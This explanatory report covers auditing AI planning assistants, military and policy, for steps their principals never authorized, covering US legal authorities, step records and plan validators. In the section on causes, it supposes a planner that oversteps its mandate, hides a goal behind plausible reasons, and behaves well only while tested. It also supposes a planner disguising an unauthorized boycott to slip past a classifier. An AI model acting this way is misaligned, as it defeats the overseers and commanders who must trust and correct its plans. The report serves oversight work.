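# Auditing AI Planning Assistants for Measures Their Principals Never Authorized

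## What AI planning assistants do and what counts as an unauthorized measure

An AI planning assistant is software that drafts plans or recommends courses of action to decision-makers. Armed forces use such systems to prepare operations, allocate supplies and choose targets, and officials use general-purpose chatbots for policy papers and reports. Many newer systems run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to written instructions.

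Such a planner works on behalf of a principal, the person or body whose authority limits it. The principal sets a goal and permits certain measures for reaching it. The planner's mandate consists of that goal and the measures that the principal both permits and is entitled to permit. A planner can propose steps outside its mandate, and hurried staff may carry them out without noticing that nobody approved them. An overseer is a person or body that checks the planner's output for such steps on the principal's behalf.

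### From a goal to a set of options

Military staffs plan in a set order, and developers have mostly fitted their software into it. In the South Korean design study *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) divide planning into four parts. In mission analysis, the staff works out the objectives, operating environment, resources and constraints. It then develops courses of action, which are candidate plans that a decision-maker can compare. It analyses these through wargames, simulations and risk assessments, and the commander chooses one. A separate intelligence process runs alongside and predicts what the enemy will do, so an error there carries over into every option.

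In this sequence, the staff lists limits on the principal's authority among the constraints during mission analysis. If the staff omits them or words them loosely, every later option will have the same gap.

Few AI planning assistants are open to outside inspection, and Park and colleagues complain that security rules prevent most technical details from being published. COA-GPT, a research system from the US Army Research Laboratory, is an exception because Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published its full instructions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where a task force had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective on the far side.

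The model's standing instructions describe its role as a commander's assistant, list the commands it may issue and include short excerpts of military doctrine. The commander adds the objective, a description of the terrain and a list of every friendly and hostile unit with its position. Within seconds the model returns one or more courses of action, each with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The commander picks one, comments on it in ordinary language and receives a revised version. Once the commander approves, the software simulates the plan and reports a score. After human feedback, the best version of the method came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, although it lost more of its own units than the expert did.

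The list of permitted commands has only two entries: move to a point and fight whatever is in the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. That list is the system's action space, the set of actions a planner can choose or recommend. The model's summary could include a bribe for the bridge guards, but no command would make a unit pay it.

The other detail is how plans are judged. The simulation gives ten points for each unit that advances over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and takes away ten for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly loss. Damage to a town beside the bridge would not change the score. Goecks and Waytowich also require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, suited to the objective, acceptable in its balance of risk and gain, and distinct from the alternatives. They do not require it to explain whether the commander has authority for each step. This omission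 hardly matters when only two commands are available, but it matters a good deal once a planner writes in free prose, because the plan can then include any measure the model can describe.

### Systems in use and on trial

Thunderforge is the clearest current case of a planner that works in prose. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that could digest large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, automatically wargame courses of action and compare their risks. The first users were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, and the intended work included developing campaigns and allocating resources across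 a theater. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* adds that staff officers would review the drafts.

An official told Defense One (2025) that Indo-Pacific Command planned to include Thunderforge in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise. The system can also critique plans. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several AI agents that examine a war plan from different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners overlooked. The project was evidently still active in autumn 2026, when Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* offered readers results from both commands.

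The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, has spread much further. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data in a single view, and its best-known use is targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of the US campaign against Iran. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened accounts from 1 October to authorized personnel at every level of the commands concerned.

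Maven does more than plan, and only some of its functions raise the problem of unauthorized measures. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of AI decision support: taking in data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that implement a decision, sharing information, and connecting to other military systems. Its examples of generating insights differ greatly in breadth. For an officer who directs artillery, a system suggests which units are best placed to engage a threat. For a combatant commander, who runs operations across a region, it points out unusual behavior by an adversary and offers suggestions "to mitigate or deter." The artillery officer is choosing among units, but deterrence can work through sanctions, publicity, alliances or pressure on an adversary's supporters, most of which lie outside a commander's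 authority.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, has the loosest boundaries of all. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. The military version of ChatGPT supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). More than two million people used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Some of this use closely resembles civilian policy work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the portal to draft their reports to Congress.

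The Army has taken COA-GPT beyond the video game, trying it with soldiers at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 during its largest experimental exercise. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports the program manager's view that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle. His group's solution is to let leaders draw on a shared map. A drawing shows fairly well where a unit should go, but it conveys much less about what the unit may not do on the way.

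Other projects are at earlier stages. NATO's training center in Norway ran its first AI-enabled wargame in November 2025 (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *From Strategy to Code*, 2025). A US Air Force official said at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies that the service plans to use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for its own side and for the simulated enemy (Losey, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, lists among its priorities an Agent Network for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

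### Ends, ways, means and channels

Strategists commonly break a plan into ends (what it should achieve), means (the resources it uses) and ways (the methods that connect the two). A principal usually states the ends carefully, since they are the reason for the plan, and a budget or a list of forces fixes the means. A planner has the most freedom in choosing the ways, and most unauthorized steps appear there.

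A second scheme sorts the ways by the kind of state power they use: diplomatic, informational, military or economic (DIME). Different parts of a government hold these powers, so the scheme also shows roughly who may authorize what. For example, a foreign ministry negotiates and a treasury imposes sanctions, and neither takes orders from military commanders.

It leaves out social measures, which work through people's ties to one another. A government can try to influence a foreign union, a church, a diaspora community or a minister's old university friends. Such a measure may have an economic or political effect, but it works through loyalty, faith or friendship, and often no ministry is clearly responsible for it. With social measures included, a plan can take effect through five channels: military, diplomatic, economic, informational and social.

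In a simulated crisis in December 2023, a language model whose task was policy rather than maneuver moved readily across these channels. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, held at George Mason University, about a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. One team of people played a committee of senior officials on the US National Security Council, and an unmodified GPT-4 played the same committee in parallel. The people relied on threats of force, offensive cyber operations, broad sanctions and naval escorts for merchant shipping. The model mainly recommended high-level diplomacy. It also proposed measures the people had not considered, including a public communications strategy to win support at home and abroad and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda.

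In the debriefing, the human players said that if an aide or an AI assistant had suggested such options, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them. Jaffer and Jones were comparing human and machine choices, so they did not ask who had the power to order a persuasion campaign aimed partly at the American public, a question an overseer would have to ask. The game is weak evidence about models in general because it ran once, with a single model that is now several generations old, and Americans played China. Its value lies in the players' reaction, which shows how receptive people can be to an idea from an unexpected source.

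### An invented example: the strait

In an invented case, a rival state is harassing merchant ships in a strait, and a naval staff asks a planner to keep the strait open for 30 days. The staff is authorized to use escorts, patrols and messages through the foreign ministry. The planner's draft includes all of these, but it also calls for insurers to raise premiums on the rival's ships, friendly journalists to run stories the staff supplies, and dockworkers in foreign ports to refuse the rival's cargo.

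| Step in the draft | Channel | Position under the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts for merchant ships | Military | Permitted |
| Patrols in the strait | Military | Permitted |
| Messages through the foreign ministry | Diplomatic | Permitted, by that route only |
| Insurers raise premiums on the rival's ships | Economic | Outside |
| Friendly journalists run supplied stories | Informational | Outside |
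| Foreign dockworkers refuse the rival's cargo | Social, with an economic effect | Outside |

Each addition could plausibly help. Higher insurance premiums and stranded cargo would make the confrontation more expensive for the rival, and hostile press coverage might isolate it. A staff officer who read the draft with only the goal in mind could find all six steps sensible.

The entry for the foreign ministry shows that a planner can use a permitted channel in ways its mandate does not cover. If the planner had the fleet commander telephone the rival's ambassador, the measure would be diplomatic but still unauthorized, because the staff had no permission to bypass the ministry.

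### What makes a step off-mandate

An off-mandate step is a step in a plan that uses a measure or channel outside the mandate, whether or not it does harm. The principal may never have permitted the measure, or may have no power to permit it. In the strait case, the insurance step would remain off-mandate even if an admiral read and signed it, because a naval staff has no authority to direct the insurance market. The admiral can take the idea to a part of government that has that authority, or drop it.

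Whether a measure is legal is separate from whether it is authorized. Dockworkers in some countries may lawfully refuse a cargo, and an insurer may generally reprice a risk, so the draft could exceed the mandate without breaking any law. Conversely, the mandate permits patrols, but a patrol that fires on an unarmed fishing boat very probably commits a crime.

Whether a measure is authorized is also separate from whether it is harmful or unwise. The supplied stories might be accurate and hurt nobody, yet still be unauthorized. A schedule that uses up every escort in the first ten days, with 20 days left to cover, would be foolish, but every part of it would be within the staff's authority.

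These distinctions limit what an overseer can learn from existing tests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, presents a benchmark that scores the military decisions of language models for legal risk and moral harm. A planner that scores perfectly on both could still enlist the dockworkers without authorization. An overseer who screens only for illegal or harmful steps will miss unauthorized steps that are lawful, harmless and clever, which a staff is more likely to adopt. An off-mandate finding means that nobody with the necessary authority has approved the step. It does not condemn the idea, and a principal may respond by seeking approval.

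### Why a recommendation matters

An AI planner with no connection to any outside system can still bring about a boycott if an officer reads its suggestion, finds it reasonable and calls a contact in the union. Developers often respond to worries about planners by pointing out that the software only advises. Scale AI promised that Thunderforge would be "always under human oversight," Breaking Defense reported. That promise covers who decides on a proposal, but not what happens once someone agrees to it and people carry it out.

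In some systems, few steps separate approval from action. Once a person approves, Maven automatically sends target information and firing orders to the artillery units, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. They expect decision-support systems at higher headquarters to generate the written orders that put a decision into effect. The approval may then be the last time anyone looks at the step. Economic, informational and social measures need even less equipment. Emailing a journalist, for example, requires no ships or ammunition.

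The form of the advice also affects what people notice. In the Taiwan Strait game, the model produced a long list covering nearly every angle each turn, while the human team concentrated on a few pressing decisions. Three off-mandate steps are much harder to spot in a draft of sixty steps than in a draft of six. Comparing options may not help either. If the planner writes all the courses of action and includes the insurance step in each, the commander cannot avoid that step by choosing a different plan.

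### Three causes that need different checks

An overseer that finds the dockworkers in the draft still has to work out why they are there, because the remedy depends on the cause.

The simplest explanation is a vague mandate. Suppose the staff had asked for "escorts, patrols and other appropriate pressure." A planner that responds with a boycott has filled a gap the staff left. The fault is in the tasking, so retraining the model would be wasted effort. To check this explanation, the staff can name the permitted measures and channels, run the planner again and see whether it still proposes a boycott.

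In other cases the mandate is clear and the planner pushes the stated goal too hard. Developers train and score planners on results, and an extra measure may improve the result. COA-GPT's scoring rule shows how this could arise. If a model earned points only for ships that pass safely, and could use more than two commands, any pressure on the rival that let one more ship through would raise its score, regardless of who suffered the side effects. Measures with this cause should be more common when the goal is harder to reach without them. They would appear more often when the staff has four escorts than when it has 20, and fade once escorts alone can do the job. Auditors can check for this by measuring a plan's side effects and by running tests in which the goal conflicts with the limits. Researchers already use such tests to count how often AI agents exceed their authorization.

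The most troubling explanation is a hidden goal, one that the principal did not set and the planner does not disclose. The planner may have acquired it because training went wrong or because somebody tampered with the model. For example, a planner might favor whatever damages the rival's trade and use the strait only as a pretext. It might propose boycotts in ports that have no connection with the strait, or boycotts that begin after the 30 days are over. A tighter mandate may only teach it to choose more acceptable wording. The reasons it gives for its recommendation deserve little trust on their own, since a planner with a hidden goal would offer reasons that fit the official goal. Overseers have to compare those reasons with what the planner does across many versions of the problem, including versions in which the suspect step cannot help the stated goal.

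The causes can also combine, as when loose wording lets an overzealous planner go further than its principal intended. One draft is not enough to tell the causes apart, because each can produce the same sentence about dockworkers with a plausible reason attached. To separate them, an overseer needs to run the planner repeatedly, changing the mandate, the resources and the scenario one at a time. Even then, a planner with a hidden goal could defeat the comparison by recognizing the test and behaving well until it ended.

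## Stating which measures a planner may recommend

Changing a planner's mandate between runs is useful only if an overseer can tell in every run whether a step falls within it. The mandate's wording has to start from the law, because a principal cannot delegate authority it does not have. In the United States, separate offices hold the authority for economic, informational and covert measures, and a military commander has little of it.

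### Who may approve which measure

The main American statute for economic pressure on foreign states in peacetime is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then lets him block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, but he may not use these powers to stop news feeds, films or other informational materials from crossing the border. The text of the act published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, limits the powers to the declared threat and requires a new declaration for a new threat. An emergency declared over the rival's missile program would not obviously cover its harassment of ships in the strait.

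Even a president can misjudge the limits of such a power. In 2025 Donald Trump imposed tariffs under IEEPA, relying on its permission to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the total tariff rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that use of the act by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The majority held that none of the nine verbs describing what the president may do with foreign-owned property under IEEPA includes raising revenue, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. An overseer therefore needs to know the legal basis for an approval as well as who gave it.

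Hidden measures need a different document. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the government's role. Only the president can authorize one, and he must issue a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding first, he may decide and put it in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and state whether outsiders will too. No finding can authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute, and no covert action may aim to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

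That statute exempts traditional military activities. Congress has placed clandestine military information operations in that category, in a note to the U.S. Code section *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, and another section does the same for operations in cyberspace. The exemption changes who is told about an operation and when. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, intelligence agencies must generally notify Congress before a covert action, whereas the Pentagon generally reports its secret operations after they begin. A naval staff still needs authorization from the president or the secretary of defense to start a secret information campaign.

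A combatant commander can approve a plan for military information support operations, which use messages to influence foreign audiences. The U.S. Code then requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress within 48 hours after the plan goes into effect.

The limits are stricter at home. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* bars the Defense Department from spending money on publicity or propaganda inside the United States unless a law specifically authorizes it. Protect Democracy's *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026) traces a similar government-wide ban back to 1951. That ban also covers private contractors, and the advocacy group warns that violations can lead to removal from office or criminal penalties. Officials may explain a policy openly, but self-serving publicity could fall under the ban. The domestic half of GPT-4's campaign in the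 Taiwan Strait game could too.

| Measure | Who can approve it in the United States | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking foreign-owned property | President, after declaring an emergency | Only for the declared threat; no tariffs |
| Covert influence on conditions abroad | President, in a finding | No aim of influencing American politics or media |
| Clandestine military information operation | President or secretary of defense | No aim of influencing American politics or media |
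| Military information support plan | Combatant commander | Notice to Congress within 48 hours |
| Publicity or propaganda inside the country | Nobody, unless a law authorizes it | Covers contractors too |

The supplied news stories in the strait example could fall into several of these rows. If the staff hides its role and writes for foreign readers, it needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president. Openly attributed stories might fit a combatant commander's information plan. If the staff secretly aims the stories at American readers, no executive official can approve them. A label such as "informational" is therefore too coarse for an overseer to tell who, if anyone, could approve the stories.

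Britain assigns comparable powers to different offices. Under its Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a minister can impose sanctions to further a foreign policy objective without declaring an emergency. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state authorize the intelligence services to carry out acts abroad for which they would otherwise be liable in Britain. Planning methods vary less between the two countries. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2019) guides commanders and staffs across the alliance, and Britain intends to republish the June 2026 edition with added national elements. Allies could share a planner fairly easily, but each would have to supply its own table of authorities.

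### Constraints, restraints and the tests for a valid plan

Military staffs already write down some limits. In American joint doctrine, a constraint is something a higher command requires, and a restraint is something it forbids. In the strait case, "send all messages through the foreign ministry" is a constraint, and "do not enter the rival's territorial waters" is a restraint. Neither category clearly covers a measure that nobody mentioned, so a planner given only these two lists could reasonably treat a dockworkers' boycott as an available option.

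The definition of planning offers a better default. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* describes joint planning as working out how to use military capabilities to achieve objectives at an acceptable level of risk. On that reading, insurers and dockworkers are not available means unless some other authority supplies them. A language model might not infer this limit, because its training text covers every kind of statecraft, so a staff has to write it down.

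The doctrine also gives five tests for a course of action. The plan must be adequate to accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance, feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its balance of cost and risk, distinguishable from the other options, and complete, covering who will do what, where, when, how and why. COA-GPT's instructions required explanations on points much like the first four tests. The phrase "within the commander's guidance" comes closest to addressing authority, but a plan that enlists insurers can pass all five tests if the guidance does not mention them.

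### A record for each step

An overseer can close this gap by requiring the planner to fill in the same fields for every step: the actor who carries it out, the measure, the channel, the target, the intended effect and the authority that covers it. The strait draft then looks like this:

| Actor | Measure | Channel | Target | Intended effect | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frigates | Escort convoys | Military | Merchant ships | Ships pass safely | Tasking order |
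| Patrol ships | Patrol the strait | Military | Rival's boats | Less harassment | Tasking order |
| Foreign ministry | Deliver messages | Diplomatic | Rival government | Rival pulls back | Tasking order, by this route only |
| Insurers | Raise premiums | Economic | Rival's shipowners | Rival's costs rise | None |
| Journalists | Run supplied stories, source hidden | Informational | Foreign readers | Rival loses support | None |
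| Foreign dockworkers | Refuse cargo | Social | Rival's exporters | Rival's trade falls | None |

The authority field should cite a clause in a document, because a planner can write "approved" even when nobody has approved the measure. The measure field has to record whether the government hides its role, because the measure's treatment under American law depends on it. The actor column gives a quick first check, because the last three rows all depend on people outside the government. Covert-action findings must also state whether third parties will take part.

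Officials already complete similar forms. The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon's notice to Congress about an information support plan to describe the plan's objectives, target audience, tactics, personnel, funding, duration and desired outcome. Asking a planner for six fields per step would not be unusual, although a sixty-step draft would need 360 entries and someone to check them.

With these records, the basic test compares two sets. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the software that keeps AI agents within their permissions, Zhou and Zhang (2026) write the test as *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*. Here *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set available under the current grant, meaning the authority that somebody has delegated for the task. The plan passes if every permission it requires is in *G*. In the strait draft, three required permissions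 are missing from *G*, so the plan fails whatever its merits.

### Permitted lists, forbidden lists and classifiers

A principal can define *G* by listing permitted measures, listing forbidden ones, or letting the planner write freely and using a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to decide which steps fall outside *G*. The choice matters most for measures on neither list.

Under a permitted list, a planner may recommend only the measures listed. COA-GPT's two commands form such a list, as do the fixed menus of moves in many wargames with language models. Oversight is easy because software can check each step against the list, but the planner cannot offer a good idea that the staff failed to anticipate.

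A list of forbidden measures allows the planner to recommend anything not on it. This keeps the planner more useful and suits a mandate with a few firm limits, such as a ban on entering certain waters, but it is a poor way to restrict a model that can suggest hundreds of ways to pressure a foreign government. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) combines a permitted list with a forbidden one. It grants a list of powers, then exempts informational materials, humanitarian donations and ordinary travel from them. Staffs could write mandates the same way, listing permitted measures first and then exceptions.

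A classifier lets the planner write ordinary prose, as Thunderforge and the chatbots on GenAI.mil already do, but the classifier's errors become serious in long drafts. Suppose it catches 95% of off-mandate steps and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. In a draft of sixty steps with three off-mandate, it would raise about six flags on average, half of them false. If its errors are independent, it would also miss at least one of the three about one time in seven. A miss could be more likely if the planner describes the boycott as "engagement with port stakeholders". Zhou and Zhang point to a related weakness in systems that turn written policies into automatic checks, which are correct only if the translation preserves the restriction.

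A classifier works better for filling in the step record than for deciding whether the mandate allows a step. It can propose the entry "social channel, foreign dockworkers," and a fixed rule can then check whether the mandate covers it. A reviewer who disagrees with the result can see whether the entry or the rule was wrong.

### Planning languages and automatic validators

Computer scientists have long written plans in a form that software can check. The best-known notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), dates from 1998. It describes a situation as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes. If *s* is the current set of facts and *a* is an action, the next set is

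*γ*(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

To apply an action, the software removes the facts that the action deletes and inserts the ones it adds. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is applied and the goal holds at the end. A validator such as VAL, a standard tool at planning competitions, runs through the plan this way and reports any step that fails.

Authority can be one of the preconditions. "Escort a convoy" might require the facts "frigate ready" and "escort authority held." The staff's file contains both at the start, so the step passes and adds the fact "convoy through." "Ask insurers to raise premiums" would require "authority over insurers held." The file doesn't contain that fact and none of the staff's own actions can add it, so the validator stops at that step.

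This works only if the planner cannot create authority facts for itself. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that must send a report to an approved partner. The assistant may use a trusted directory to identify the partner as Alice, because the user has already permitted sending the report to that partner. If a document it retrieves contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, the assistant should not comply, because the document cannot extend the user's permission. Similarly, an intelligence report that an ally favors a boycott may inform the staff but cannot authorize a boycott.

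Restrictions can also disappear when somebody converts a mandate into code. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an assistant to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver the summary to Bob. They state the requirement as

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of controls that implement it. *E* gives everything those controls allow, *α* restates this in the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. If a programmer shortens "messages through the foreign ministry" to "diplomatic messages," *α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) grows to include a telephone call from the fleet commander to the rival's ambassador, and the validator would pass a step that the principal had ruled out.

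A validator also does not check whether the description of each action is accurate. It can prove that a plan obeys the rules in its file, but not that an escort will get a convoy through or that the file lists all the effects of the escort.

### Plans built from registered capabilities

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, goes further and builds the plan itself from a fixed catalog of tools. Ordinary software converts the catalog into the planning language PDDL, treating each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model turns the user's request into goals. A conventional planning program then searches for the shortest sequence of catalog tools that reaches those goals, so the plan cannot include a tool outside the catalog. The language model fills in the details, and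 software checks each call before it runs.

If the program examines every reachable situation without finding a plan, it returns NOPLAN. This result would be valuable to a principal. If four escorts cannot keep the strait open, an ordinary chatbot may propose an unauthorized boycott to make up the shortfall, whereas this kind of planner would report that the permitted measures are not enough. The guarantee covers only the catalog as its programmers wrote it, and Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often the program returns NOPLAN.

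The tests covered everyday tool use, such as travel requests and retail orders. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which a phone must have cellular service before it can send a message, the method raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, from 52.3 to 81.2 out of 100. In the scenarios that depend on such device settings, which are the most relevant to mandates, the model scored 62.8 on its own, 79.6 when given the same rules as written notes, and 98.4 when the planner enforced the rules in software.

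That advantage may not carry over to stronger models. Shrestha and colleagues also replaced the planning program with a language model that wrote the plans itself. The change lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by up to 16.8 points but made little difference to GPT-5 mini on most tasks. In military planning, the guarantee is a stronger reason for enforcement than the scores, because an overseer wants to know that a forbidden step cannot appear.

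Two features of the method need changing before anyone uses it to enforce a mandate. First, the catalog records what a tool can do, but Shrestha and colleagues leave authorization to the surrounding application. Second, the planning model ignores which person or place a fact refers to. A lookup for Paris makes "latitude" available in the plan for Nice as well, and a later stage has to supply the missing lookup. Authority facts must name their targets, because otherwise permission to send a message to one government would count as permission to send it to any.

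### Comparing plans by the authority they need

A plan may stay within its mandate and still use more authority than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang argue that the choice of plan comes before the choice of permissions. In their example, an assistant could prepare a report by processing the approved records locally or by collecting a larger set of data and sending it to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan but not for the task. They call the access and disclosure that a plan requires its "authority exposure" and suggest weighing it alongside cost and the user's effort.

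When every option from a planner includes the insurance step, the planner may have shown only that its own plans need authority over insurers. An overseer can ask for the best plan that uses only escorts, patrols and ministry messages. If that plan keeps the strait open equally well, the insurance step is unnecessary.

Plans cannot always be ranked by authority exposure. One plan might need permission to use a neighbor's port, while another might need permission to share intelligence with an ally, and no formula determines which is the greater demand. Zhou and Zhang recommend presenting such plans side by side and showing what each one requires.

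The order of the checks matters too. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that software reject unauthorized options before ranking the rest by reliability, speed and cost. They report no test results, but the reasoning is sound, because if a planner treats missing authority as a penalty to weigh against benefits, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Their design also forbids an agent from passing on more authority than it received, which matters when several AI agents draft parts of one plan.

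### Where a written mandate fails

Commanders often express their intent in broad verbs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe campaigns that "shape the operational environment," which almost any measure in any channel could do. A planner with permission to shape the situation around the strait could classify all six steps as shaping. Even after full argument, judges can disagree about what such a verb covers. In the tariff case, three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with the other six over "regulate," and four appeals court judges had also dissented. A classifier will not resolve such disagreements by pattern matching. A staff can instead replace "shape" with entries from the step record, such as daily patrols in a named area, but this reduces the room to adapt that commanders partly intend broad verbs to leave subordinates.

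A second difficulty is that nobody can list every measure in advance. Suppose the planner suggests asking a satellite company to publish photographs of the harassment. The idea is on neither the permitted list nor the forbidden list, so the first would block it and the second would let it through. A classifier with only five categories may put it in whichever is closest. It would help to add an "unknown" category and always send the measures in it to a person. Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which describe what a tool can access, what it sends to whom and what it changes. Applied to plans, these would let a staff judge an unfamiliar measure by its effects. For the photographs, the contract would record a private company, a worldwide audience and pressure on the rival, enough to show that a naval tasking order does not cover the measure. But the check misses any effect that the contract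 omits.

A tighter mandate can also exclude useful measures. A planner limited to escorts and patrols will never tell the admiral that insurance might work better than either, and the admiral will never think of asking the treasury. The players in the Taiwan Strait game were open to such unfamiliar ideas. Because rejected ideas don't appear in the finished plan, a staff could keep losing them without noticing. The staff can estimate the loss by occasionally running the planner without restrictions, outside the live planning process, and having officials judge what the restricted version left out.

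The hardest failure arises when every step is permitted but the combination is not. Suppose each convoy may close the main channel to other traffic for two hours, and the planner schedules five convoys a day. Each convoy stays within its limit, but together they close the channel for ten hours a day. The rival's merchant ships wait, miss their slots in port and become riskier to insure, so insurers raise premiums even though no one has contacted them. The planner has achieved the effect of the forbidden insurance step, although every row of its plan is labeled "escort, military, tasking order."

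Zhou and Zhang describe a simpler version in which a user permits the purchase of one item. An agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, and they buy two. The remedy is a shared limit from which each agent must reserve its part before acting. The naval staff could likewise cap the total closure of the channel at three hours a day, but they would first have to recognize that closure could be a problem. Systems that search a history of actions for prohibited combinations have the same limitation, because someone must first think of the combinations to prohibit.

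When nobody has set the right cap, an overseer can compare schedules to look for delay that contributes nothing to safe passage. If another timetable brings the same ships through just as safely and closes the channel for only three hours, the planner's choice of ten hours needs an explanation. The reason may be innocent, such as tides or refueling. Premiums also tend to rise around any naval confrontation, so an increase alone does not show that the planner sought it.

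### Letting the planner propose anything, with labels

Given these costs, one might reply that a planner should be free to propose anything if it labels off-mandate options and lists them separately, because advice doesn't commit anyone to act and leaders benefit from hearing about measures they could seek permission to use. Zhou and Zhang support a version of this in which the software first looks for an adequate plan within the existing grant, then presents any extension for separate approval, explaining what it would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. American law has a comparable process for covert action. When deciding whether a new undertaking under an existing finding is significant enough to report to Congress, the president must consider whether it requires an expansion of existing authorities.

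The arrangement is sensible for senior officials, who can take an idea to the right ministry, but it depends on three conditions. First, the planner must not be the only one to assign the labels, since a planner with a hidden goal could put the boycott in the permitted section under a harmless name. Second, the main plan must work without the labelled steps. An overseer can test this by deleting them and running the validator again. If the plan fails without the boycott, the boycott was not optional. Third, the labelled options should go to an office that can approve or refuse them. If they go to the officers who carry out the plan, one of them may call the union without approval.

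Where approving a plan automatically generates orders, as in parts of Maven, labeling a step as off-mandate may not stop it from becoming an instruction. In those systems, the plan a commander can approve should contain only measures on the permitted list, and off-mandate ideas should go in a separate document that cannot generate orders. Nobody will have the authority to approve some of these ideas, such as secret stories aimed at the principal's own citizens in the American case. The document should mark them as closed so that nobody mistakes them for requests awaiting a signature.

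## Tracing each step of a plan to its source and authority

To check the planner's labels, an overseer needs a record of how each step got into the plan. This record, the plan's provenance, extends the six-field step record with the objective each step serves, the evidence and assumptions behind the step, who or what proposed it, and every later change to it.

For the dockworkers' boycott, the record might show that the step is meant to keep the strait open, and that it relies on a report about the rival's exports and an assumption that the unions will cooperate. It might also show that the model proposed the step, that it entered the plan in the third version, and that no authority covers it. Each entry affects what the overseer does next. For instance, if the step had come from a staff officer who typed "consider the port unions" into a comment, retraining the model would not fix the problem.

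### Older methods for linking steps to purposes

Analysts at RAND, a research institute that works closely with the US military, developed an early form of this tracing to help decide what equipment to buy. Kent's *A Framework for Defense Planning* (1989) linked official statements of strategy to what military units can do, and those capabilities to purchasing programs. Thaler's *Strategies to tasks* (1993), a short report for the Air Force, presented a framework for linking means and ends.

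The method works down through a hierarchy. The *Strategies-to-Tasks Overview*, a briefing page on the Federation of American Scientists website, starts with the national military strategy and descends through national military objectives, campaign objectives, operational objectives, operational tasks and functions to equipment. Pirnie and Gardiner (1996) used a similar hierarchy in *An Objectives-Based Approach to Military Campaign Analysis* to study campaigns, and put the missions of combatant commanders in the middle.

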